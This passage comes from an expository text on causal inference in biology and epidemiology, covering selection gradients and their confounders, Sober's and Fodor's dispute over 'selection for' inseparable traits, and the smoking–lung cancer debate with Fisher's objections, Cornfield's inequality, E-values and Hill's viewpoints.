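Lande and Arnold tested their method on two groups of animals that had been through storms, including the house sparrows, dead and alive, that Hermon Bumpus had collected after a winter storm and described in 1899. For the sparrows, Svensson reports gradients between −0.27 and −0.52 for traits related to size, so smaller birds survived better. A bird one standard deviation above the mean in one of these traits, but average in the others, would have a relative fitness 27 to 52% lower than average.

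Arnold collected the second group, 94 stink bugs, on the shore of Lake Michigan, where 39 were alive and 55 dead. He had measured four parts of each bug, including the scutellum, a plate on its back. The results, which Holsinger reproduces, are in units of standard deviations, with standard errors after the gradients:

| Trait | Selection differential | Selection gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Head | −0.11 | −0.03 ± 0.17 |
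| Thorax | −0.06 | 0.58 ± 0.19 |
| Scutellum | −0.28 | −0.17 ± 0.15 |
| Wing | −0.43 | −0.74 ± 0.18 |

The gradient for thorax size is strongly positive, although the differential alone would suggest that thorax size hardly mattered or that a large thorax was a slight disadvantage. The two differ mainly because thorax and wing size correlate 0.71, and bugs with large wings died more often. The thorax's own contribution of 0.58 was almost cancelled by −0.53 through the wing (0.71 × −0.74), and another −0.12 came through the scutellum and head. The total is −0.07, which matches the differential in the table apart from rounding. Bugs survived best if they had small wings for the size of their thorax, a pattern that no study of single traits would have found.

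The size of these gradients surprised biologists, many of whom thought natural selection was too weak to measure in the field. But storms are not typical, and Lande and Arnold suggested that strong selection may be confined to short periods of high mortality, since a population that constantly lost so many animals would die out.

Later reviews found weaker selection on average. Joel Kingsolver and colleagues gathered published gradients in 2001 and found an average strength of 0.16, according to Svensson. Because this average ignores the direction of selection, chance error inflates it. Even when a trait has no effect, a small sample rarely gives an estimate of exactly zero. Michael Morrissey and Jarrod Hadfield estimated this error from the small subset of studies that had repeated their measurements over time. Their results suggest that the true average could be as low as 0.05. Svensson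 still considers this strong selection, since a gradient of 0.05 can change a population considerably over many generations.

### Unmeasured traits

Thomas Mitchell-Olds and Ruth Shaw set out the main statistical objections in *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection* (1987). A selection gradient adjusts only for the traits in the regression, so an unmeasured trait can still cause the result, as body size did in the lizards.

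Kingsolver and Schemske (1991) describe a real example, Bernard Crespi and Fred Bookstein's reanalysis of Bumpus's sparrows. They included all nine of Bumpus's measurements in one regression, and selection appeared to act on weight in females and on total length and weight in males. When they left out total length and weight, they found no significant selection in females, and selection in males appeared to act on wing length. A biologist who had only the other seven measurements could have given a plausible explanation of how wings help a sparrow survive a storm.

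Measuring more traits creates a second difficulty, collinearity, in which traits correlate so closely that the data contain little information about their separate effects. If chance raised the differential for legs in the lizard example from 0.40 to 0.45, the gradients would change from 0.5 for body size and 0 for legs to about 0.39 and 0.14, and body size would still look more important. If the traits had correlated 0.95 instead of 0.8, the true differentials would have been 0.5 for body size and 0.475 for legs. The same error of 0.05 would then give gradients of about 0.01 for body size and 0.51 for legs, and the biologist would attribute almost the entire effect to the wrong trait.

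Larger samples reduce the error, but they don't help with a trait that nobody measured. Mitchell-Olds and Shaw recommended experiments to identify causes. According to Svensson, they regarded a gradient as a provisional hypothesis to test with such experiments.

Where an experiment is impossible, evidence about what a trait does can support the regression. In 1977 a drought killed most of the medium ground finches on Daphne Major, in the Galápagos. The birds ate the small seeds first, and the large ones that remained were hard to crack. CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits* reports that every measured trait increased among the survivors, but that the gradients mainly showed selection for heavier birds and deeper beaks. Beak length may have increased only because it correlated with those traits. An unmeasured trait could still have explained the result for beak depth, but researchers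 had separate evidence that birds with deeper beaks can crack larger seeds, which strengthens the case that beak depth itself mattered.

### Good conditions

The missing variable can also be something other than a trait, such as the food supply. In the late 1980s Trevor Price and colleagues showed how an animal's condition can make a trait look selected when it is not. A bird that hatched where food was plentiful may grow larger and also raise more chicks, even if its size has no effect on how many it raises. Food is then a confounder, and a regression that omits it gives size a positive gradient.

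Mark Rausher suggested adding condition to the regression as another trait, which works if somebody can measure it. He and others also developed an approach that compares the inherited part of the trait with the inherited part of fitness. This helps because a good food supply can make a bird larger but can't give it genes for large size. Even so, the same genes may affect both size and another trait that is the real cause of success.

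In *The use of multi-response models to improve inferences about natural selection*, Dobson, Pick and colleagues propose a way to test whether a trait affects fitness directly, using repeated measurements of the same animals. They split the selection gradient into three parts, which compare different individuals, the same individual at different times, and different shared environments, such as years. If the trait affects fitness directly, a given increase in the trait should bring the same change in fitness in all three comparisons. The ordinary gradient is an average of the three, weighted by how much of the trait's variation lies at each level.

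Suppose half of the variation in the birds' size lies between years, and good years produce both larger birds and more chicks. The gradient between years is 0.6, but within a year larger birds have no more chicks than smaller ones, and an individual has no more chicks when it is heavier. The ordinary regression gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which looks like substantial selection for size, but splitting the variation shows that all of it comes from differences between years.

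Unequal gradients don't always rule out causation. If birds compete for a fixed number of nest sites, size may help a bird only by making it larger than its rivals. Average success is then no higher in years when all the birds are large, so the gradient between years is zero even though size matters. Measurement error can also shrink the gradient within individuals. Equal gradients are consistent with causation but don't prove it, because a confounder could in principle act equally at all three levels.

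### Direct and total effects

A multiple regression also assumes a particular causal diagram, in which every trait has its own arrow to fitness and the traits may correlate but don't affect one another. Kingsolver and Schemske point out that many other diagrams are possible. They recommend comparing the alternatives with path analysis, the method that Wright's rule for adding up paths comes from.

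One study followed wild radish plants from flower to seed. The number of pollen grains in a flower had a small negative direct effect on how many seeds the plant fathered. But flowers with more pollen attracted more small bees, and their visits led to more seeds, so the indirect effect was positive and fairly large. A regression that controlled for bee visits would have made abundant pollen look slightly harmful.

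Morrissey (2014), in *Selection and evolution of causally-covarying traits*, argues that biologists have often misread selection gradients because a gradient measures only a trait's direct effect on fitness. That effect can shrink to zero once the regression includes the mediator. The gradient still predicts evolution correctly when combined with the right genetic covariance matrix, G, but it doesn't measure the trait's total effect on fitness. Morrissey therefore defines an extended selection gradient, η, which adds up the effects along every causal path from the trait to fitness. He considers it closer to what philosophers mean by selection *for* a trait, as opposed to selection *of* a trait that merely accompanies success.

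He tested the idea on records of 1,284 female Soay sheep born on the Scottish islands of St Kilda between 1985 and 2009. Lambs that were heavier in August survived their first winter more often. Birth weight had very little direct effect on survival, but heavier newborns became heavier by August, so its total effect was positive. Being a twin had a negative total effect, mostly because twins weighed less both at birth and in August. In an ordinary regression on all the traits, birth weight and twin status would have seemed hardly to matter.

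The extended gradient is only as accurate as the diagram it is based on. In the sheep, the order of events helps, since August weight can't affect birth weight. But when adult traits develop together, timing doesn't show which affects which. Kingsolver and Schemske therefore limited path analysis to two roles. It could suggest traits to test in experiments and, once the experiments had identified the traits that matter, it could be used to compare the importance of the routes by which they act.

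### Why a trait is favoured

Even a correct gradient does not explain why the trait affects fitness. Michael Wade and Susan Kalisz argued in 1990 that the reason lies in the environment, so biologists should alter the environment as well as the trait. In Svensson's imaginary example, birds of prey favour small voles, while competition in a crowded population favours large ones. The gradient for body size could therefore be correctly measured as positive in one valley and negative in the next. A biologist who knew only the gradients could not predict what would happen if the birds left.

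Researchers have done some experiments of this kind, such as removing the insects that eat a plant or changing the number of competitors. But many environments cannot be manipulated, and comparing natural populations often takes thousands of animals. A gradient from one place and season is therefore weak evidence about another, even without confounding.

In 1988, Alan Grafen objected that Lande and Arnold had measured the wrong thing. He thought most biologists want to know why male red deer have such large antlers, not whether antler size is changing now. He distinguished adaptation (what a trait is good for) from selection in progress. To learn what the spots on a butterfly's hindwing do, he proposed adding or removing spots rather than recording how butterflies with different natural numbers of spots fare.

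Svensson replies that the distinction is less sharp than Grafen made it. If the current average number of spots is the best one, butterflies with more or fewer must do worse, which is itself a form of selection in progress. Lande and Arnold's full regression can detect this selection because it includes the square of each trait as well as the trait itself. But this answers Grafen only if enough variation remains. If past selection has left nearly every butterfly with the same number of spots, positivity fails, and there are almost no differing butterflies to compare. An experimenter can create the missing cases with paint. Neither method can show why the spots first appeared, which was part of Gould and Lewontin's complaint.

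### Andersson's widowbirds

Malte Andersson had already run the kind of experiment these critics wanted. The male long-tailed widowbird of Africa has an extremely long tail, and a natural explanation is that females prefer it. But the male's condition could be a confounder, because a male in good condition might both grow a long tail and attract females for another reason, such as his vigour.

In an experiment published in 1982, Andersson cut the tails of some male widowbirds and glued extra length onto those of others. Svensson reports that longer tails increased mating success. Because tail length no longer depended on a male's condition, Andersson didn't need to measure condition or know which other traits females notice. Handling is also unlikely to explain the result, because the males with lengthened tails were handled too.

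The experiment showed that tail length affects mating success, but not that the whole correlation among males with unaltered tails is causal. Good condition may also improve a male's mating success regardless of his tail, in which case an ordinary selection gradient would overstate the tail's effect. Mating success is also only one component of fitness, and a tail that attracts females could still shorten a male's life.

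Most traits are harder to alter than a tail. Barry Sinervo and colleagues altered the size of lizard eggs, but Svensson names beak size and body size in birds as traits that experimenters cannot easily change. Body size is especially difficult because a larger bird is also heavier and needs more food, so changing its size would change those traits too.

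## If two traits always occur together, which one was selected for?

Lande and Arnold's regression can separate two traits only if they sometimes occur apart. Suppose body size and leg length in the drought-stricken lizards correlated perfectly, instead of at 0.8, and the survivors were 0.5 standard deviations above the original mean in both. The equations for the two traits would then be identical:

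0.5 = β for body size + β for leg length

Gradients of 0.5 and 0 solve this equation, but so do 0 and 0.5, or 0.9 and −0.4. Catching more lizards wouldn't help, because each one would have legs exactly as long as its body size predicts. Philosophers have disagreed about what follows from such cases, and some have concluded that the theory of natural selection is faulty.

### Selection of and selection for

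The philosopher Elliott Sober drew the distinction at the centre of this dispute, between "selection of" and "selection for", in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*. He illustrated it with a toy, which he describes again in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010). The toy contains large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls, along with a stack of disks whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. When a child shakes it, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones settle in the middle and the green ones reach the bottom. If reaching the bottom counts as success, there is selection of green balls, because they succeed, but selection for small size, because size determines whether a ball fits through the holes.

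The same distinction applies to organisms. There is selection of a trait T if individuals with T have higher average fitness than those without it, as Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, puts it (a *bubbe meise* is a grandmother's tale). There is selection for T only if having T causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. With w for relative fitness, the two definitions correspond roughly to the notation for observing and intervening:

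Selection of T: E[w | T=1] > E[w | T=0]

Selection for T: E[w | do(T=1)] > E[w | do(T=0)]

If two traits always occur together, the first line is true of both or of neither. The second can be true of just one.

### The argument from hearts

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, doubted that natural selection could favour one such trait over the other. He raised the problem in a 2007 London Review of Books essay, *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, and developed it with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini in the book *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Both men were atheists and accepted that species descend from common ancestors, but they rejected natural selection as the explanation of how species change.

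In one example, some animals in a population have hearts and others don't. Every heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, so the two traits always occur together. Some generations later, all the animals have hearts. Most people would say that pumping was selected for and the noise was a side effect.

Sober reconstructs the argument against saying that there was selection for pumping but not for thumping. It has four premises. The first is that if the claim is true, certain counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened in other circumstances) must also be true. For instance, if some hearts had pumped silently and others had thumped without pumping, the silent pumps would have spread and the thumpers would not.

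The second premise is that only the intentions of an agent who does the selecting, or a law about which traits selection favours, could make such a counterfactual true. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor illustrates the role of intentions with a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell. Even if the best-selling plants always have elaborate roots, she is selecting for price and not for roots, because she has price in mind. If buyers began to prefer plants with short roots, she would breed those instead.

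The third premise, which nobody in the dispute denies, is that natural selection has no mind, so it has no intentions that could determine which trait was selected for.

The fourth premise is that there are no laws of selection either, because whether a trait is useful depends so heavily on circumstances. Green skin hides an animal only against a green background, and it may also hide the animal from potential mates. Fodor thinks neither large nor small animals do better in general, since the world is full of both. If all four premises hold, it is false that there was selection for pumping but not for thumping.

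### What Fodor said he meant

Several critics took this to mean that there is no fact about which of two inseparable traits helps an animal survive. In their replies for the paperback edition of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini call that view "preposterous". They agree that one trait may cause fitness while the other merely accompanies it, and that scientists can often find out which. If someone gets tipsy on whisky with ice, for example, scientists can easily test each ingredient without the other.

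Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's stated complaint is that Darwin's theory offers no mechanism by which selection could distinguish causes of fitness from their correlates. In a letter to the Times Literary Supplement (reprinted in Cobb, 2010, *In the TLS, F & P-P claim an "egregious misreading"*), they compare Darwin to a stockbroker who advises them to buy low and sell high but won't explain how. They argue that only things with minds can run experiments, so natural selection can't test a heart that pumps without thumping. It responds only to the correlation between traits and fitness, which is the same for pumping and thumping.

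The critics had some grounds for their reading. The four premises lead to a conclusion about the hearts themselves rather than about a gap in a theory. The book also says on one page that what Sober's toy does is independent of colour, and on the next, in a passage Sober quotes, that one might equally describe the toy as sorting for colour. But Fodor had made his position fairly clear in the letters that followed his 2007 essay. He wrote that he wasn't asking how biologists know which trait selection favoured, and that traits which always occur together in nature can still be distinguished in principle.

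### Sober's reply

Sober answers that selection for a trait is an ordinary causal relation. If animals survived because their hearts pumped blood, and not because their hearts thumped, then there was selection for pumping and not for thumping. No further mechanism has to detect the cause and act on it, just as no part of the toy has to detect the size of a ball.

In *It Got Eaten*, Godfrey-Smith describes an animal whose outer and inner colours always occur together. A predator spots the animal because its outer colour stands out, and eats it. The outer colour contributed to this death, but the inner colour, which the predator couldn't see, did not. The same can be true of a thousand such deaths, and if the colours are inherited, the better camouflaged form will spread. Godfrey-Smith thinks that asking how selection could "see" the difference treats selection as something in addition to these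 lives and deaths.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that this makes the theory circular. If "selected for" just means "causes reproductive success", then saying that a trait was selected for because it causes success explains nothing, just as being a bachelor doesn't explain being an unmarried man. They are right about that sentence, but biologists mainly use selection to explain why a trait is common now. Hearts are common because they helped earlier animals survive and offspring inherited them. This explanation isn't circular, because the cause lies in earlier generations and the effect in later ones.

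The second premise also looks weak, partly because of a concession in a note to *Against Darwinism*. Fodor accepts there that a machine like Sober's sorts by shape or size rather than colour, and says that the machine's structure makes the relevant counterfactuals true. That structure is neither an intention nor a law of selection, and Sober asks why nature shouldn't contain such structures too. The way a heart supplies the body with oxygen seems to be one, since it determines what would happen to an animal whose heart thumped without pumping.

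### Are there laws of selection?

Sober also rejects the fourth premise. His main example is Ronald Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio, in which mating is random, sons and daughters take equal resources to rear, and every offspring has one mother and one father. Suppose a population has 80 males and 20 females, who produce 100 offspring between them. The average male then has 1.25 offspring and the average female has 5. A parent who produced only daughters could therefore expect four times as many grandchildren as a parent who produced the same number of sons. In general, there is selection for producing whichever sex is in the minority.

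The model supports counterfactuals because it can be used to predict what would happen in populations that have never existed. It also handles the dependence on circumstances that troubled Fodor, by including those circumstances in the statement. Biologists call it a model rather than a law, and Sober considers it a mathematical truth. He argues that this status doesn't rescue the argument. If laws must be empirical, the model supports counterfactuals without being a law, so the second premise is false. If they needn't be empirical, the model counts as a law of selection, so the fourth premise is false.

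Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini make two objections to this use of models. They say that real laws of selection would need a separate term for every kind of creature and every kind of environment, whereas the law of gravity needs only masses and distances. They also say that such models show what follows from certain idealizations but don't reveal causes. Fisher's model seems to meet both objections. It has no terms for species or habitats, only for mating, the resources needed to raise each sex, and the numbers of each sex. It also identifies a cause, the higher average number of offspring among members of the rarer sex.

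But Fisher's model doesn't fully solve the problem of inseparable traits. Suppose every bird that produces only daughters also has blue feathers, and no other bird does. The model implies that selection favours producing daughters when females are scarce. But blue feathers might also make a difference, by attracting mates or predators, and a biologist could rule that out only by knowing how the feathers affect survival and mating.

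### Separating what nature never separates

Experiments can show which of two linked traits matters. Sober suggests two experiments on the heart, one that muffles its noise while letting it pump and one that stops the pumping while letting the noise continue. If only stopping the pumping harmed the animals, pumping would be the trait that matters.

He describes a similar method for two genes, A and B, that always occur together in a natural population. Researchers can disable gene A in some laboratory animals, gene B in others, and both in a third group. Suppose 80% of normal mice and 80% of mice without gene B survive a cold winter, but only 40% survive without gene A or without both genes. Then gene A aids survival and gene B doesn't. The third group matters because one gene can compensate for the loss of the other. If 80% survived without A and 80% without B, but only 40% without both,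 then either gene would be enough, and a researcher who disabled only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither had any effect.

Fodor's answer to such proposals was that scientists can run these experiments but selection can't. This is true, but it is an objection only if a trait has to be identified as the cause before it can have an effect. A muffled heart would keep an animal alive even if nobody had ever compared it with a noisy one.

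### No fact and no evidence

The claim that there is no fact about which trait was selected for is different from the claim that the data can't show which one was. If the second claim is true, one answer may still be correct, but the available observations fit both equally well. Sober's reply succeeds against the first claim in the case of hearts, and Fodor says he never held that claim. The second claim is true whenever the only data are observations of traits that always occur together. In the terms used for causal designs, positivity fails completely, because no animal has one trait without the other.

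Experiments can't always supply the missing evidence, because they use living animals and the question is often about animals that lived long ago. Sober calls this irrelevant to Fodor's argument, which covers present selection as well as past. But it matters to a biologist who wants to know why a trait evolved. Silencing human hearts today might shorten some lives, because doctors listen to hearts to detect faulty valves, but that wouldn't show that the noise helped the first animals with hearts. A fact about past selection can therefore exist even if no evidence of it survives.

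For some pairs of properties, there is no fact about which one was selected for. In a passage that a reader quotes below Cobb's post, the philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher discuss a sieve that lets through only balls with a radius of one inch, all of which are blue. They say there is a fact about whether the sieve selects for size or colour, but none about whether it selects for radius or diameter. Nobody could change a ball's radius without changing its diameter, so no experiment could separate their effects, even in principle.

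Fodor's best-known example is harder to classify. He asked whether polar bears "were selected for being white or for matching their environment". The philosopher Tim Lewens proposed dyeing some bears green. If they did just as well, whiteness would probably be a by-product of something else, such as warm fur. If they did worse, colour would matter, but the test wouldn't show whether the advantage came from whiteness or from the match, because a green bear on snow is neither white nor camouflaged. Fodor pointed out that a different background would separate the two traits, since a white bear in an orange landscape would be white but conspicuous.

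In the causal diagram, white fur makes a bear match the snow, which helps it approach seals unseen. Matching is a mediator, so whiteness and matching both cause the bear's success, and we don't need to choose between them. The heart is different because its thumping plays no part in how pumping keeps an animal alive.

### What can decide between them

When two traits always occur together, more observation of the same kind can't show which one was selected for. We need either an intervention that separates them or knowledge of how the selecting process works. Biologists don't need an experiment on Godfrey-Smith's animal if they know that the predator hunts by sight and that the inner colour is never visible. Kitcher and the biologist Jerry Coyne imagine that all the polar bears with a lucky mutation happened to be born on a Thursday. They conclude that being born on a Thursday wasn't selected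 for, because the day of birth played no part in how the bears hunted.

Both kinds of evidence rest on assumptions. A device that muffles the heart might also make it beat less efficiently, which would make the noise look useful. Knowledge of the process can be incomplete, too. If the pigment inside Godfrey-Smith's animal also protected it from infection, the inner colour would still be irrelevant to predators, but the pigment would affect survival.

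People who build AI systems have an advantage over biologists because they often write the selection process themselves. Suppose a company trains 50 versions of a coding model and releases the ten that pass the most tests. Those ten are also the only versions that write long comments in their code. The list of released models can't show whether the comments mattered. The company can see from its selection script, which counts only passed tests, that nobody chose models for their comments. But if writing comments helped the models produce correct code, there was also selection for comments in Sober's sense, even though the script never measured them. To find out, the company could run the same models with comments switched off and count the passed tests again.

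## How did the smoking debate answer the objection of an unmeasured trait?

Epidemiologists who suspected in the 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer could not switch smoking on and off, as a company can with comments in code, because nobody may order people to smoke for 20 years. They had to argue from correlations, without knowing which substance in the smoke might cause the cancer. Their leading critic was Ronald Fisher, who had pioneered the randomized experiment and whose model of the sex ratio Sober used against Fodor. Fisher suggested that an unmeasured, inherited trait might cause both the smoking and the cancer.

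### The evidence of the 1950s

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis probably accounted for only part of the increase. To look for other causes, *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) compared 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals with 709 patients who had diseases other than cancer. Each pair was matched by sex, age group and, in most cases, hospital. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, only two had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men without cancer.

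This design, called a case-control study, starts from the outcome and looks back at the trait. It can't measure risk directly, because the researchers decide how many cancer patients to include. It can compare odds instead. The odds of being a smoker were 647 to 2 among the men with lung cancer and 622 to 27 among the others, a ratio of about 14. The statistician Jerome Cornfield showed in the 1950s that when a disease is rare, this ratio is close to the relative risk, which is the risk among people with the trait divided by the risk among people without it. The figure of 14 is very rough because the cancer group included only two nonsmokers.

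The interviewers nearly always knew who had a diagnosis of lung cancer, so they might have pressed those patients to remember more cigarettes. Doll and Hill checked this by looking at 209 patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have lung cancer. Those patients reported smoking about as much as others without the disease, so the interviewers' beliefs can't explain why lung cancer patients reported smoking more.

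Other researchers recorded people's smoking first and then waited to see who died. Burney (1959), the US Surgeon General, quoted results from one such study, in which the death rate from lung cancer per 100,000 was 7 among nonsmokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among heavy smokers. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn followed 187,783 American men for 44 months and published their results in 1958. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (1959) reviewed the research in *Smoking and lung cancer*. According to Zwahlen (2009) in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, they used a relative risk of about 9 for smokers in general and 60 for heavy smokers.

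### Fisher's inherited constitution

Doll and Hill wrote that they couldn't think of any common cause that would make people smoke and then give them cancer 20 to 50 years later, but Fisher could. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958), he pointed out that when A and B are correlated, A may cause B, B may cause A, or something else may cause both. Randomizing A would rule out the last two explanations. But randomizing smoking would mean forbidding a thousand randomly chosen teenagers to smoke and forcing another thousand to smoke at least 30 cigarettes a day. Researchers therefore had to rule out the alternatives some other way, and Fisher didn't think that 19 studies of the same kind had done so.

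R. A. Fisher took seriously the idea that cancer might cause smoking. A slight chronic inflammation, years before any tumour appeared, might lead people to smoke for comfort. But he thought a common cause was more likely, and the obvious candidate was the genotype, a person's genetic make-up. Inbred strains of mice differed in how often they developed cancer and in which types. If smokers and nonsmokers differed genetically, their cancer rates would probably differ too, even if smoke were harmless.

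Fisher used twin data to argue that smokers differ genetically from non-smokers. Identical twins have the same genotype, while fraternal twins are no more alike genetically than other siblings. In German data that he reported in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), smoking habits differed distinctly in 12 of 51 identical pairs (24%) and 16 of 31 fraternal pairs (52%). A writer in *New Scientist* objected that identical twins may copy each other. Fisher replied in *Cancer and Smoking* (1958) with data on identical female twins. Habits differed in 4 of the 27 pairs separated at or soon after birth and in 5 of the 26 pairs raised together, so imitation could explain little of the resemblance.

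In his view, it also did not prove that smoking caused lung cancer that heavy smokers had more of the disease than light smokers, or that people who gave up had less. Genes that influence whether people smoke may also influence how much they smoke and whether they manage to stop. The genetic hypothesis would then account for both findings, as well as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

Fisher used the data on inhaling to raise his most awkward question for Doll and Hill. If smoke causes cancer by touching the lungs, smokers who inhale should be at greater risk. Yet 61.6% of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67.2% of the smokers with other diseases. Fisher later obtained the counts for each level of smoking and published them in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959). Among men whose maximum had been 15 to 24 cigarettes a day, 68% of the cancer patients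 inhaled, compared with 78% of the others. The share who inhaled was lower among the cancer patients in four of the five groups. Fisher wrote that anyone willing to infer causes from associations should also advise smokers to inhale.

The difference in inhaling counts more against one account of how smoke causes cancer than against the claim that it does. Doll and Hill noted that nobody knew the size of the particles that carried the harmful substance, or therefore where in the lungs deeper breathing would leave them. The difference also became insignificant when they compared the lung cancer patients with all the other patients interviewed.

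The twin data support only half of Fisher's hypothesis. They are evidence that genes influence smoking, but a confounder must also affect lung cancer other than through smoking, and the twin data provide no evidence of that. Genes also can't explain a large rise in lung cancer within 25 years, because a population's genes change too slowly. Fisher accepted this but denied that smoking explained the rise either. He argued that women had increased their smoking far more than men, yet lung cancer had risen faster in men. This argument overlooks the long delay before the disease appears. Doll and Hill had already pointed out that most women old enough to get lung cancer had never smoked or had only recently started.

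### Cornfield's inequality

Fisher had described a possible common cause without saying how strong it would have to be. Cornfield and colleagues worked this out in an appendix. Suppose that smoking has no effect and that a hidden trait, such as a gene, is the real cause. Let p be the share of smokers who have the trait and q the share of nonsmokers who have it. People without the trait have a cancer risk of r, and the trait multiplies that risk by k. The risk in each group is then an average over people with and without the trait:

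Risk among smokers = pkr + (1 − p)r = r(1 + (k − 1)p)

Risk among nonsmokers = qkr + (1 − q)r = r(1 + (k − 1)q)

Dividing the first by the second gives the relative risk that researchers would observe:

RR = (1 + (k − 1)p) / (1 + (k − 1)q)

If we removed the 1 at the start of the numerator and of the denominator, the fraction would be exactly p/q. Adding 1 to both halves of a fraction that is greater than 1 makes it smaller, so:

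p/q > RR

If an unmeasured trait fully explains an observed relative risk of 9, the trait must be more than nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. It must also multiply the risk of cancer by at least 9, because even if every smoker had the trait and no nonsmoker did, the relative risk would only equal the trait's own effect on risk.

Few traits could meet these conditions. If 12% of nonsmokers had the gene, more than 108% of smokers would need to have it, which is impossible. A gene that multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 20 and occurs in half of smokers but a tenth of nonsmokers would produce a relative risk of (1 + 19 × 0.5)/(1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 3.6, well short of 9. Cornfield and colleagues concluded that smoking must be a cause, since "no such agent has been found or suggested".

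Schield (1999) reports in *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions* that Fisher never replied to Cornfield's argument. Fisher's twin data couldn't have answered it, because they don't show how common any gene is among smokers and nonsmokers. Cinelli and colleagues call Cornfield's calculation the first empirical use of sensitivity analysis and arguably the most successful.

In a commentary that Schield quotes, the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke says the inequality makes plausible candidates for the hidden trait hard to find, but doesn't prove that no such trait exists. He adds that a small relative risk leaves room for more candidates but doesn't show that the association is confounded.

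Geneticists have since found variants on chromosome 15 that are a little like Fisher's gene. They affect how much people smoke, and researchers cited in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) have linked them to lung cancer. But these variants are also common in people who have never smoked, so they can't be nine times as common in smokers. Identical twins allow a more direct test because they have the same genes. In pairs where only one twin smoked, researchers later found more lung cancer among the smokers.

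### The E-value

A modern version of Cornfield's argument combines his two conditions. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a limit on the relative risk that a hidden trait can create. Write a for p/q, the number of times more common the trait is among smokers. For any given a and k, the apparent relative risk is largest when every smoker has the trait, so that p = 1 and q = 1/a. Putting these values into the equation for RR gives:

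Largest possible RR = ak / (a + k − 1)

The E-value is the size that a and k must both reach, if they are equal, to explain away the whole association. Replacing both with E gives E²/(2E − 1) = RR, and the solution is:

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

For smoking, the E-value is 9 + √72, or about 17.5. A hidden trait would be just strong enough to produce the association if it were 17.5 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and multiplied the risk of cancer by 17.5. If one figure is smaller, the other must be larger. A trait only ten times as common among smokers would have to multiply the risk by 81. For a relative risk of 1.5, the E-value is only about 2.4.

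MacLehose, Ahern and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Making Assumptions in Bias Analysis*, urge researchers to notice an extreme assumption in the E-value formula. A trait as strong as the E-value fully explains the association only if every exposed person has it. If only half of smokers had the trait, and both ratios were still 17.5, it would produce a relative risk of about 6.3 rather than 9. The E-value can therefore make an association look easier to explain away than it is.

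Others worry that researchers use the E-value to make their results look more robust than they are. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 87 papers that reported a total of 516 E-values. Only 14 of the papers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main findings. Kaufman (2020) describes this use of E-values as a way to deflect concern about confounding. Poole (2020), in *Continuing the E-value's post-publication peer review*, doubts that the measure is needed and asks how often an unsuspected confounder has turned out to explain an association that scientists took seriously.

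An E-value is calculated from the relative risk alone, so it can't show whether a strong enough confounder exists. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* therefore recommends that researchers name the confounders they have in mind and compare the E-value with the known effects of similar variables. In comparisons of AI models, general capability is an obvious possible confounder, and any sensitivity analysis has to allow for one at least as strong. An E-value also doesn't account for other errors, such as patients misremembering how much they smoked.

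### Hill's viewpoints

In a 1965 lecture, *The Environment and Disease*, Austin Bradford Hill (the Hill of Doll and Hill) described nine considerations that can help people decide whether an association is causal:

- strength
- consistency across studies
- specificity, or whether the trait is linked to one outcome in particular
- the order of events
- dose-response, or whether more of the trait brings more of the outcome
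- biological plausibility
- coherence with other knowledge
- experiment
- analogy with known causes

Hill emphasized that these were guidelines rather than criteria, as Cox and Wermuth (2004) note in *Causality*. A causal claim can be true even if it fails most of them, although a cause must come before its effect.

Hill put strength of association first. One of his examples was John Snow's work on cholera in Victorian London, where customers of a company supplying sewage-polluted water died about 14 times as often as customers of a company with a cleaner supply. Strength matters because, by Cornfield's inequality, only an even stronger confounder could explain away a strong association. Hill also warned against dismissing a cause merely because its association with a disease is slight.

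The dose-response relationship is stronger evidence against a genetic explanation than Fisher allowed, because Cornfield's inequality applies separately to each level of smoking. Fisher was right that a gene could influence both whether people smoke and how much. But to explain the death rates that Burney quoted, the gene would have to be more than 6 times as common among light smokers as among nonsmokers, more than 12 times as common among moderate smokers and more than 23 times as common among heavy smokers. No more than about 4% of nonsmokers could then carry it.

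Hill used "experiment" to mean taking preventive action, such as reducing the dust in a workshop or stopping smoking, and seeing whether the disease declines. He thought this could provide the strongest support. Such action is closer to an intervention than comparing people whose habits stay the same, though it falls short of a randomized trial if people choose for themselves whether to change.

Hill considered biological plausibility helpful but said that we can't demand it, because what seems plausible depends on "the biological knowledge of the day". When he and Doll published their study of smoking and lung cancer in 1950, the only cancer-causing substance that chemists had found in tobacco smoke was arsenic, and the evidence that it could cause lung cancer was inconclusive. If they had waited until they could name the substance responsible, they would have had to withhold their correct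 conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer.

### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed a stricter standard in 2007. According to the Russo–Williamson thesis, establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence both that the cause makes a difference to the outcome and that a mechanism connects them. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. A correlation may come from a confounder, while a real mechanism may make no overall difference because another mechanism cancels it out.

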